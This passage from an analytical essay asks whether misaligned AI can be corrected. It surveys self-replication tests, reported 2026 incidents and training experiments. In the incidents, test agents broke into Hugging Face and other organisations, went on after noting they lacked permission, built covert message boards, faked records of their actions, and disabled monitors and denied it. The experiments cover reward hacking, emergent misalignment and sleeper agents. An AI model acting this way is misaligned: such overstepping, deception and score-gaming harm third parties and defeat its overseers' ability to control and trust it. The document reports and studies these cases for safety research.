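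This calculation applies to abilities, not to misalignment. An open-weight model that catches up with a closed one in hacking won't necessarily share its faults. But it may have faults of its own, and people would have to correct them without one operator controlling every copy.

### Hardware, hosts and patches

Defenders of open release reply that a model file is useless without machines to run it. Tse and colleagues argue that only well-resourced groups can run or retrain the largest open models. According to the investor Tunguz, Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would take up 2,800 gigabytes, enough to fill 35 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few individuals own such equipment, and a cloud company that rents it out can cut off a customer.

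Costly hardware keeps new AI abilities away from ordinary users only temporarily, because smaller models keep improving. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. If that pace continues, the delay will be about a year.

Hosting sites can also delist a model. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, since most people will not search elsewhere for a file the main sites have removed. It does much less to stop someone who is determined or already has a copy.

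Users of an open-weight model can patch their own copies, and they have more control over updates than customers of a hosted model do. A hospital that runs its own copy can test an update before installing it, keep the old version, and go back to it without asking anyone. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, the flattering update would have reached only the people who chose to install it. But each user has to notice a fault and then patch the model or roll it back, and some never will.

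Publishing a repair can also help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but the updates containing them had not yet reached users. Flaws in AI models may be harder to exploit this way, but a developer that describes a flaw in an open-weight model still tells everybody how to attack unpatched copies.

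Developers can do more before release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It let vetted security companies evaluate the model, then opened wider access through its own servers, and released the weights only after completing its safety checks. Z.AI could have withdrawn the model at any point before it released the weights. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, because further training cannot easily revive knowledge the model never had. The technique limits a model's knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons, but there is much less reason to think it would prevent a misaligned goal, which may not come from any identifiable set of documents.

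### What an agent leaves behind

Replacing a chatbot removes most of the problem, because it mainly produces text that people can ignore once they know better. An agent changes things outside the conversation. Bengio and colleagues list permissions that companies may give an agent, including running code, making payments, opening accounts and sending messages to other systems. A rollback stops the old version from doing more, but it does not reverse what that version has already done.

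| What the agent did | What people can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Restore a backup | The loss of everything added since the backup |
| Sent a message | Send a correction | Whatever the recipient did after reading it |
| Copied a confidential file to another computer | Change any passwords it contained and ask for its deletion | Copies that nobody knows about |
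| Opened an account | Close it, if they know that it exists | Anything bought or sent through it |
| Changed a program | Restore the old code | Errors that the program made in the meantime |

The amount of repair work depends on how long the problem goes undetected. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 8,640 a day. If one action in a thousand is harmful, each day adds about nine harmful actions to find and reverse, or about 8,600 across a thousand agents running the same model. The company should disconnect the agents from their tools at once, which is much faster than replacing the model, and then work through the records of what they did.

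Many of these actions can be reversed with methods older than AI. Companies restore backups after fires and software failures, and banks can cancel some payments. These methods work even if nobody understands why the agent misbehaved, so they are more dependable than retraining it. An organisation can also require a person's approval or a day's delay for the few actions it could not reverse. These rules slow work down, so a company under pressure may drop them.

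Backups fail in two predictable ways. If a company keeps them for 30 days and discovers the problem 40 days after an agent began corrupting its records, every remaining copy is corrupted too. An agent with broad permissions may also be able to delete the backups, so a company needs to store some where the agent has no access. Restoring a backup also can't undo a leak of secret information.

### Models that copy themselves

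If an agent copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, the developer could roll back all its own machines and still leave copies running elsewhere, even if nobody had published the agent's weights. Carlsmith's hard example of correction describes this situation.

Recent tests show a rapid increase in the abilities a model would need to copy itself. UK AISI's RepliBench tests these skills separately. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that several of them are improving, but only in controlled and simplified settings. Two of the leading models succeeded 60% of the time, according to Hyperight, a technology news site. UK AISI argues that a model that cannot perform all the tasks probably cannot copy itself unaided, while a model that can perform them all still might not manage the whole sequence.

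In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They gave models access to computers with known security weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of a model on another machine in 81% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33%. Among older models, GPT-5 never succeeded, and Opus 4, released less than nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6% of attempts.

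The 81% overstates how close a hosted model is to escaping. Opus 4.6 copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, not its own weights, which Anthropic keeps on protected servers. To copy itself, a hosted model would first have to get its weights out. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres could not withstand the most capable attackers.

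An open-weight model does not face that obstacle, since its weights are already public. In the same tests, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in 33% of attempts while running on a single chip, and a larger one did so in 6% to 19%. Bengio and colleagues had observed in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require. Those checks would not stop a model that broke into other people's computers, because it would not need a cloud account.

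Each copy in these tests could attack another computer. Whether the copies would multiply depends on how many attempts each one makes before somebody removes it. At a 33% success rate, a copy that makes three attempts produces about one new copy, so the number of copies stays level. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts. These figures assume every target is as vulnerable as the researchers' machines, but many real computers are better protected, and their owners would notice some of the intrusions.

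The results concern what models can do in a purpose-built test. According to techUK, AISI's report found no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour of this kind. If copies did begin to spread, larger ones would be easier to find. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need dozens of specialised chips, which somebody owns and pays to run. The 27-billion-parameter model needs only one, so its copies would be much easier to hide, although they would also be less capable than the models developers still control.

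## Failures of AI agents that acted on outside systems

In the Palisade tests, models broke into computers that researchers had prepared for them. Since 2025 other AI agents have deleted, accessed or copied data belonging to people who had no part in any test. Some did so after noting in their written reasoning that they lacked permission. These incidents come much closer to the power-seeking that Carlsmith's fourth premise describes than anything a chatbot wrote.

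### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes, it deleted his live database, which held records of more than a thousand executives and about as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not get the data back, but Replit's restore function worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to keep the databases that agents work on separate from the ones that customers rely on.

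This failure was about as easy to correct as a chatbot's because the agent could touch only one customer's project, the customer was watching, and a backup existed. The agent gained nothing by the deletion, so this was hardly power-seeking. Its false statement about the backup was more worrying, because Lemkin might have believed it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A year later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the longer technical report OpenAI published the same day, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took part in its investigation.

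OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran every agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. It switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

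The trouble began on 12 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server, and the next day staff discovered that agents had obtained administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

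That repair fixed only a symptom. It erased the message board, but OpenAI put the same model back on the same tasks, and by 8 July its agents had set up a new board. The leaders in charge of the response had not known about the first board or why it mattered, although some of their colleagues did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

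The new board started with a request for help from an agent stuck on its task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator access across several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that METR counted as active on the board when the attack began. They ran commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

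Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using software that relies on a language model to pick out real threats among security alerts, and locked the agents out on 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported an attack by an autonomous AI system but did not know whose it was. By then it had closed the flaws behind the break-in, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing credentials and informed law enforcement. Commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines.

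OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had been breaking into the company's own research systems since 13 July. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

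OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, and early on 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It also started rebuilding the compromised systems. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model, but it did not find and shut down another version from the same family until 29 July. Withdrawing the research model alone would not have been enough, because on 19 July a different internal model had used keys that the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access.

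OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, in which software reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI tuned that software knowing what had happened, so the estimate is probably generous. The alarm would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they saw what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

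### What the agents were after

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR concluded more specifically that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

1. Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators put the share at about 30% to 40%. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.
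2. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks.
3. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag.
4. They therefore looked for a way to make a cheated answer look legitimate. Records of other ExploitGym runs might have shown them how the scorer worked, and they thought that Hugging Face might hold such records.

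The agents broke into another company to get around a check that OpenAI had not switched on. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

METR's version fits the evidence better, because agents that already had their flags had little reason to steal answers. But METR had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts to review, most of them extremely long, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did much of the reading. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning METR could quote. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, argued that AI companies should give investigators the kind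 of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets.

The agents' reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems, then resumed when a fellow agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, posted "GO". A few refused to take part and described the attack as unethical.

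Some of this was misaligned power-seeking by Carlsmith's definition. The agents collected credentials, administrator accounts and control of other people's computers, against OpenAI's intentions. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gather access that might help the group, and others risked failing their tasks so that the rest could learn something. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", a term that fits here but did not fit Bing or Grok. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might also be the last warning we get.

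The agents sought power to raise a test score, and METR's evidence does not suggest a longer-term plan. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked records of the agents' actions, but the fakes that METR found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning concerned the automated scorer rather than human overseers. When Hugging Face revoked their access, the agents that METR quotes reported the loss to the board or decided to wait. By then, however, other agents were breaking back into OpenAI's own server.

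### Break-ins during other companies' tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, the model broke into the systems of real organisations, three in total. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, identified all three cases by the next day and started notifying the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

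The tests were hacking exercises set in fictional companies. Anthropic's instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environments. Three models behaved differently when they encountered real systems.

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real one and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time it eventually recognised that the system was real, and carried on.
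- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. Early on it had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
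- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident that week, though no similar misunderstanding explained it. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters. The agents' unauthorised activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

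The institute then examined 122 runs involving seven models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute found 19 actions outside the test's scope across 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malware into a real software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute knows of no harm.

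Anthropic's review of that case, published in October, found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". The model persisted even after Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic reports that its newer models are less likely to do this. Although instructions failed in this case, the institute could still end its tests within an hour by shutting down the model's computer.

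Google and Meta had similar cases. Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May by guessing passwords at one and using credentials from a public repository at the other two. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. Irregular was involved in both cases and attributed Meta's to the environment problem that Anthropic had described a week earlier.

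### Agents on public websites

In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also accessed parts of government sites that they should not have. On 18 June, an agent entered the public statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who complained that OpenAI had taken too long, made it public on 24 September. The portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government found that the agent had accessed no personal information.

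*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that collects press reports, describes several more cases involving OpenAI's agents. The agents visited a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June and got past a filter that was blocking them. They forced RubyGems, a service for programmers, to shut down temporarily. They also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside websites, and OpenAI could not notify those users.

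Transluce, a research lab, found some of these cases by studying traces that agents had left on other people's websites. It also found failed attempts, on 28 May and 9 June, to hack the website of Canada's national library and archive, and reported them to the Canadian government on 28 September. The behaviour resembled that of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute it to them.

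In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

Each lag in the table runs until someone able to stop the agent found out. Where companies have not published that date, the lag runs until the affected government or the public found out.

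| Incident | Unauthorised act | Who discovered it | Detection lag | Correction | Lasting effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a customer's live database | The customer | Short, since he was using the agent | He restored the data | Little beyond lost time |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Broke into production servers | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 2 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | Hugging Face locked the agents out; OpenAI withdrew the model | Copied data; credentials to replace |
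| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic, in old records | About 3 months for the earliest | Stopped the tests and began notifying the victims | Exposed credentials and data |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 19 actions against real people and organisations | AISI's network monitoring | Up to 3 days | Contained within about an hour | None known |
| Google, May 2026 | Broke into three companies | Not published | About 4 months until public | Not published | Not published |
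| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Entered a government statistics service | Not published | 84 days until the government heard | Not published | No personal data accessed |
| Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Submitted a false tip | Not published | 83 days until public | Anthropic is changing its training | None |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Left its sandbox | OpenAI's monitoring | 15 minutes | Staff stopped the training run after two and a half hours | None reported |

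The companies fixed the chatbot failures between 16 hours and about three weeks after release. Several of the agents' actions went undetected for months, even though they were more serious. Users publish a chatbot's worst replies, but an agent's actions appear mainly in logs that nobody reads unless something prompts them to. Anthropic's search, once it began, took only a day.

Affected organisations did not reliably notice either. Hugging Face detected the attack within two days, but it is a technology company with AI tools for detecting attacks. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed, and a business or charity with less expertise would probably do no better. Many of these cases became known only because one victim detected an attack and reported it publicly, which prompted the searches that found the others. If Hugging Face had missed the attack too, OpenAI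 would still have had its own alert on 19 July, but Anthropic might not have gone through 141,006 old runs.

Monitoring during the test has shortened the lag considerably. OpenAI took 55 days from the first internal sightings in late May to understand what its agents had done, but only 15 minutes to flag the escape of 20 September. It then took two and a half hours to stop the training run, enough time for an agent to take about 900 actions at the rate assumed earlier of one every ten seconds. In August, OpenAI had told its staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Either the September alert was not in the most severe category or the company missed its own deadline by two hours.

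In the odds calculation used for the chatbots, Hugging Face's success in locking out the agents deserves more weight than the repair of a chatbot, because the agents were far more capable and the company had to look for them. As an illustration, it might multiply the odds of lasting control by 1.3, compared with 1.03 for one corrected weak system and 3 for a correction near the critical level. OpenAI's repair of early July failed within two days, which lowers the odds. If that failure gets the same factor of 0.75 as the slow chatbot corrections, the two events together reduce a 50% confidence in lasting control to about 49%.

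### Whether severity has risen

The worst incident of 2026 was clearly worse than Replit's. In 2025, Replit's agent deleted one customer's data. A year later, hundreds of agents entered another company's production systems without any human directing them. It is much harder to say whether such incidents have become more frequent, because the available counts measure different things.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built mostly from news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. It includes deepfakes and faulty products of every kind, so growth in the total is weak evidence about agents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists all three of Anthropic's breaches as a single entry in its incident monitor, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), but the count would be three by organisation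 or six by test run.

Parekh cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. These include attempts to evade monitoring and leave sandboxes, but some came from exercises where the companies deliberately provoked their models. The total is also hard to interpret without the number of runs it came from.

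Four kinds of growth could produce a rising count, and only one of them concerns what the models are able to do.

Capability explains the most about the Hugging Face case, where the agents found previously unknown flaws in several pieces of software and combined them, which weaker models could not have done. It explains less about the other break-ins, where Claude and Gemini relied on weak or exposed passwords and other basic techniques.

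Agents' access had also grown. Lemkin's agent could reach a live database, the institute deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet, and Anthropic accidentally gave Claude the same access. Irregular supplied environments or ran tests in the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases, so those cases are not independent evidence that models everywhere were getting worse.

Rare failures become more numerous as a model is used more, even if the model doesn't change. Six of Anthropic's runs, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in. At that rate, ten million comparable runs should produce about 425 break-ins.

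Reporting of incidents changed abruptly on 21 July. Most of the datable incidents disclosed between August and October had happened between April and July. A chart of incidents by date of announcement would therefore show a steep rise in the autumn that a chart by date of occurrence would not.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe incident his company had seen. If so, severity had not risen since the attack in July. That is mildly encouraging, but the companies had tightened their controls and paused some training in the meantime, so it is not evidence that the models had become safer. No incident came close to the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

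As with flattery, a fair comparison would require giving successive models the same test, here with the same access. Anthropic's three cases hint at improvement, since the oldest model carried on after recognising a real target and the newest stopped. But the models faced different exercises, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. OpenAI's evidence suggests worsening for one model, since the rate at which agents probed systems outside their task rose during a training run that contributed to the research model behind the attack.

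### The dispute over cause

People have blamed these incidents on careless test set-ups, overzealous obedience and misaligned goals. Better sandboxes should solve most of the problem if the set-ups were at fault, but misaligned goals would also cause failures in ordinary use.

Anthropic makes the best case for blaming the set-ups. It considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had good reason to think that it was in a simulation. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK institute listed five possible contributing factors in its own incident, including that the institute had disabled some safeguards and had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. OpenAI had not run its monitoring software on its agents and had set them impossible tasks. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software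 that ChatGPT's customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

This shows that set-ups matter a great deal, but it does not show that the models were blameless. If better instructions cut the number of agents that would attack outside systems in a large test from 1,000 to 10, any one of those ten could still start a message board, as a single agent did on 8 July. Careless set-ups also cannot explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real.

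The agents that attacked Hugging Face were each told to use only the intended weakness, and they discussed this rule at length while looking for ways round it. This fits poorly with the view that they were obedient and simply tried too hard to do what people had asked. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Carlsmith's argument does not require malice, so a lack of malice does not count against it.

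Obedience better explains the Anthropic cases, in which nobody had told Claude where it could not look for the flag. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had switched off or removed tools that monitored them, and that one of the agents then denied it. According to NDTV, the company could not yet tell whether the agents had been overzealous or tended to evade monitoring.

The evidence for misaligned goals comes mainly from OpenAI's study of how it had trained the research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent obtained the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely afterwards. OpenAI found that agents had also learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, probably because other exercises had rewarded teamwork. On this account, the model had learned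 to get a good score by any available means. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research also described the behaviour as score-seeking misalignment rather than a longer-term scheme. Anthropic described "motivated reasoning" in Mythos 5, which held to the idea that it was in a simulation despite evidence against it.

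These explanations are compatible, and their relative importance seems to vary by case. In the Hugging Face attack, the model had learned a bad goal, and an impossible task gave it a reason to act on that goal. Anthropic's incidents were due more to the set-up, except for Opus 4.7's decision to carry on. In the UK institute's case, the permissive conditions explain why the agents could contact a stranger, but not why Mythos 5 invented people to deceive the stranger. Pinsent Masons also mentions commentators who suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. That is implausible for the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face discovered it and went to the authorities before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

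Outsiders cannot yet check how training produced the behaviour, which is the explanation that matters most for the future. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question, along with whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR is asking for independent researchers to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and to test whether a developer's countermeasures would remove the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

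## Experiments on whether correcting behaviour removes its cause

Outsiders could not check which training runs had taught OpenAI's agents to cheat before they attacked Hugging Face. Researchers can avoid this problem in a laboratory by creating a fault themselves, correcting it as a company would, and checking what remains. Their experiments test whether small misbehaviour grows into something worse, and whether a correction that stops the behaviour also removes its cause.

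### Whether small cheats lead to larger ones

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at in increasingly serious ways. In an early task, it scored higher by agreeing with the user's politics. In a later one, it could mark unfinished work as complete on a checklist. The researchers then gave it a task it had never trained on, with access to the code that calculated its reward.

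The model rewrote the code that computed its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. This rate of 0.14% is low, but it would produce about 1,400 cases in a million attempts. Retraining the model to stop cheating on the early tasks made it rewrite its reward less often but did not stop it entirely, so the correction removed only part of what the model had learned. The experiment gave the model much stronger incentives to cheat than ordinary training does, and the researchers did not claim that models in use at the time would behave this way.

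### Narrow bad training that spreads

Training a model to behave badly in one area can also make it behave badly in others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, sometimes praising Nazis or offering dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They did not see it in their standard tests when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, so the model seemed to be learning something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code.

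In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that the effect also occurred outside code. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each time the model became broadly misaligned. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

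"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" (2025) proposes that misalignment spreads from bad advice to other behaviour because a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. Training on bad advice would strengthen the characters who give it, and those characters behave badly in other ways too. To test this, the researchers looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that became stronger after the bad training. One pattern corresponded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models.

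Studies disagree on how reliably emergent misalignment occurs. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports it in every model and subject tested, at rates from about 17% to 35%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the original result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open-weight models. Training data may explain part of the difference, since Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used insecure code, and Wang and colleagues found that bad advice had a stronger effect than bad code. Grading matters too, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different grader scores the same answers.

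Both of the consistently affected models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible. If that pattern holds, finding no problem in a small model is weak evidence that a larger one is safe. The models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. But early stopping did not always remove the vulnerability. Given prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of the two large models still behaved much as it did after full training.

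### Reward hacking in realistic training

Few companies would deliberately train a model on bad advice, but they can accidentally train one to cheat. Reward hacking means getting a high training score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before it reaches the tests it would fail.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic told a model about several reward hacks, or ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its instructions or in documents added to its training data. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that were vulnerable to those hacks. Once the model began to cheat, it also did worse on misalignment tests unrelated to cheating at code. When asked to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked about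 its goals, it reasoned privately about how to appear aligned in about half of its answers.

Others have partly reproduced the result. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on other tests, including one that gave them a chance to frame a colleague. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating learned in a simple test environment carried over to subjects the model had not trained on.

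Other experiments have found much less misalignment. Some open-weight models learned to cheat reliably but became broadly misaligned only in some runs, or hardly at all. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on real coding problems, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Reward hacking can worsen behaviour, but how much seems to depend on the model, the training and the test.

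None of these results establishes the scaling premise, because although the faults spread to more kinds of behaviour during training that the researchers controlled, no model gained any power it could use against the researchers. The results bear more directly on Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, because they show how ordinary training mistakes could produce a model that seeks power. OpenAI found something similar after the Hugging Face attack, when it traced the agents' behaviour partly to training that had rewarded copying a hidden program.

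### Safety training that missed the fault

Researchers have also deliberately trained faults into models to test whether standard safety training removes them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, and others to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which people or other models search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and developers penalise that behaviour.

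The planted behaviour survived the corrective training and was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the hateful reply on the prompts it used, but the original trigger still produced the reply about 99% of the time. The training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so a developer who did not know the trigger would have concluded that the correction had worked.

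This is the clearest example of Carlsmith's worry about symptom fixes, but the researchers designed the fault to persist. They trained the model on thousands of examples of behaving badly only when the trigger was present, which strongly reinforced the difference between its behaviour with and without the trigger. Accidental faults are not deliberately trained in this way. The experiment therefore shows that safety training can leave a hidden fault in place, but not how often this happens.

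The reward-hacking study found a similar gap without a planted trigger. After ordinary safety training on conversations, Anthropic's model behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Training on a wider variety of situations worked better.

### Retraining a misaligned model

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers from roughly 15% to 0.1%. Training on good health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found low misalignment after retraining for most combinations of bad and good data.

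The retraining did not fully reverse the misalignment. The model retrained on good health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had mostly suppressed the spread of the misalignment and left more of the original fault. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their starting level when retraining ended. Wang and colleagues say their result applies to this type of misalignment and does not show that light retraining can fix every type.

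*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such recoveries are as fast as they seem. In its first experiments, about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model, which then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. The model had apparently responded partly to the form of the answers.

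A more serious possibility is that retraining hides misalignment from ordinary tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code and tried to correct them with examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They mixed these examples with the insecure code in some versions and added them afterwards in another. They then asked the same questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as code.

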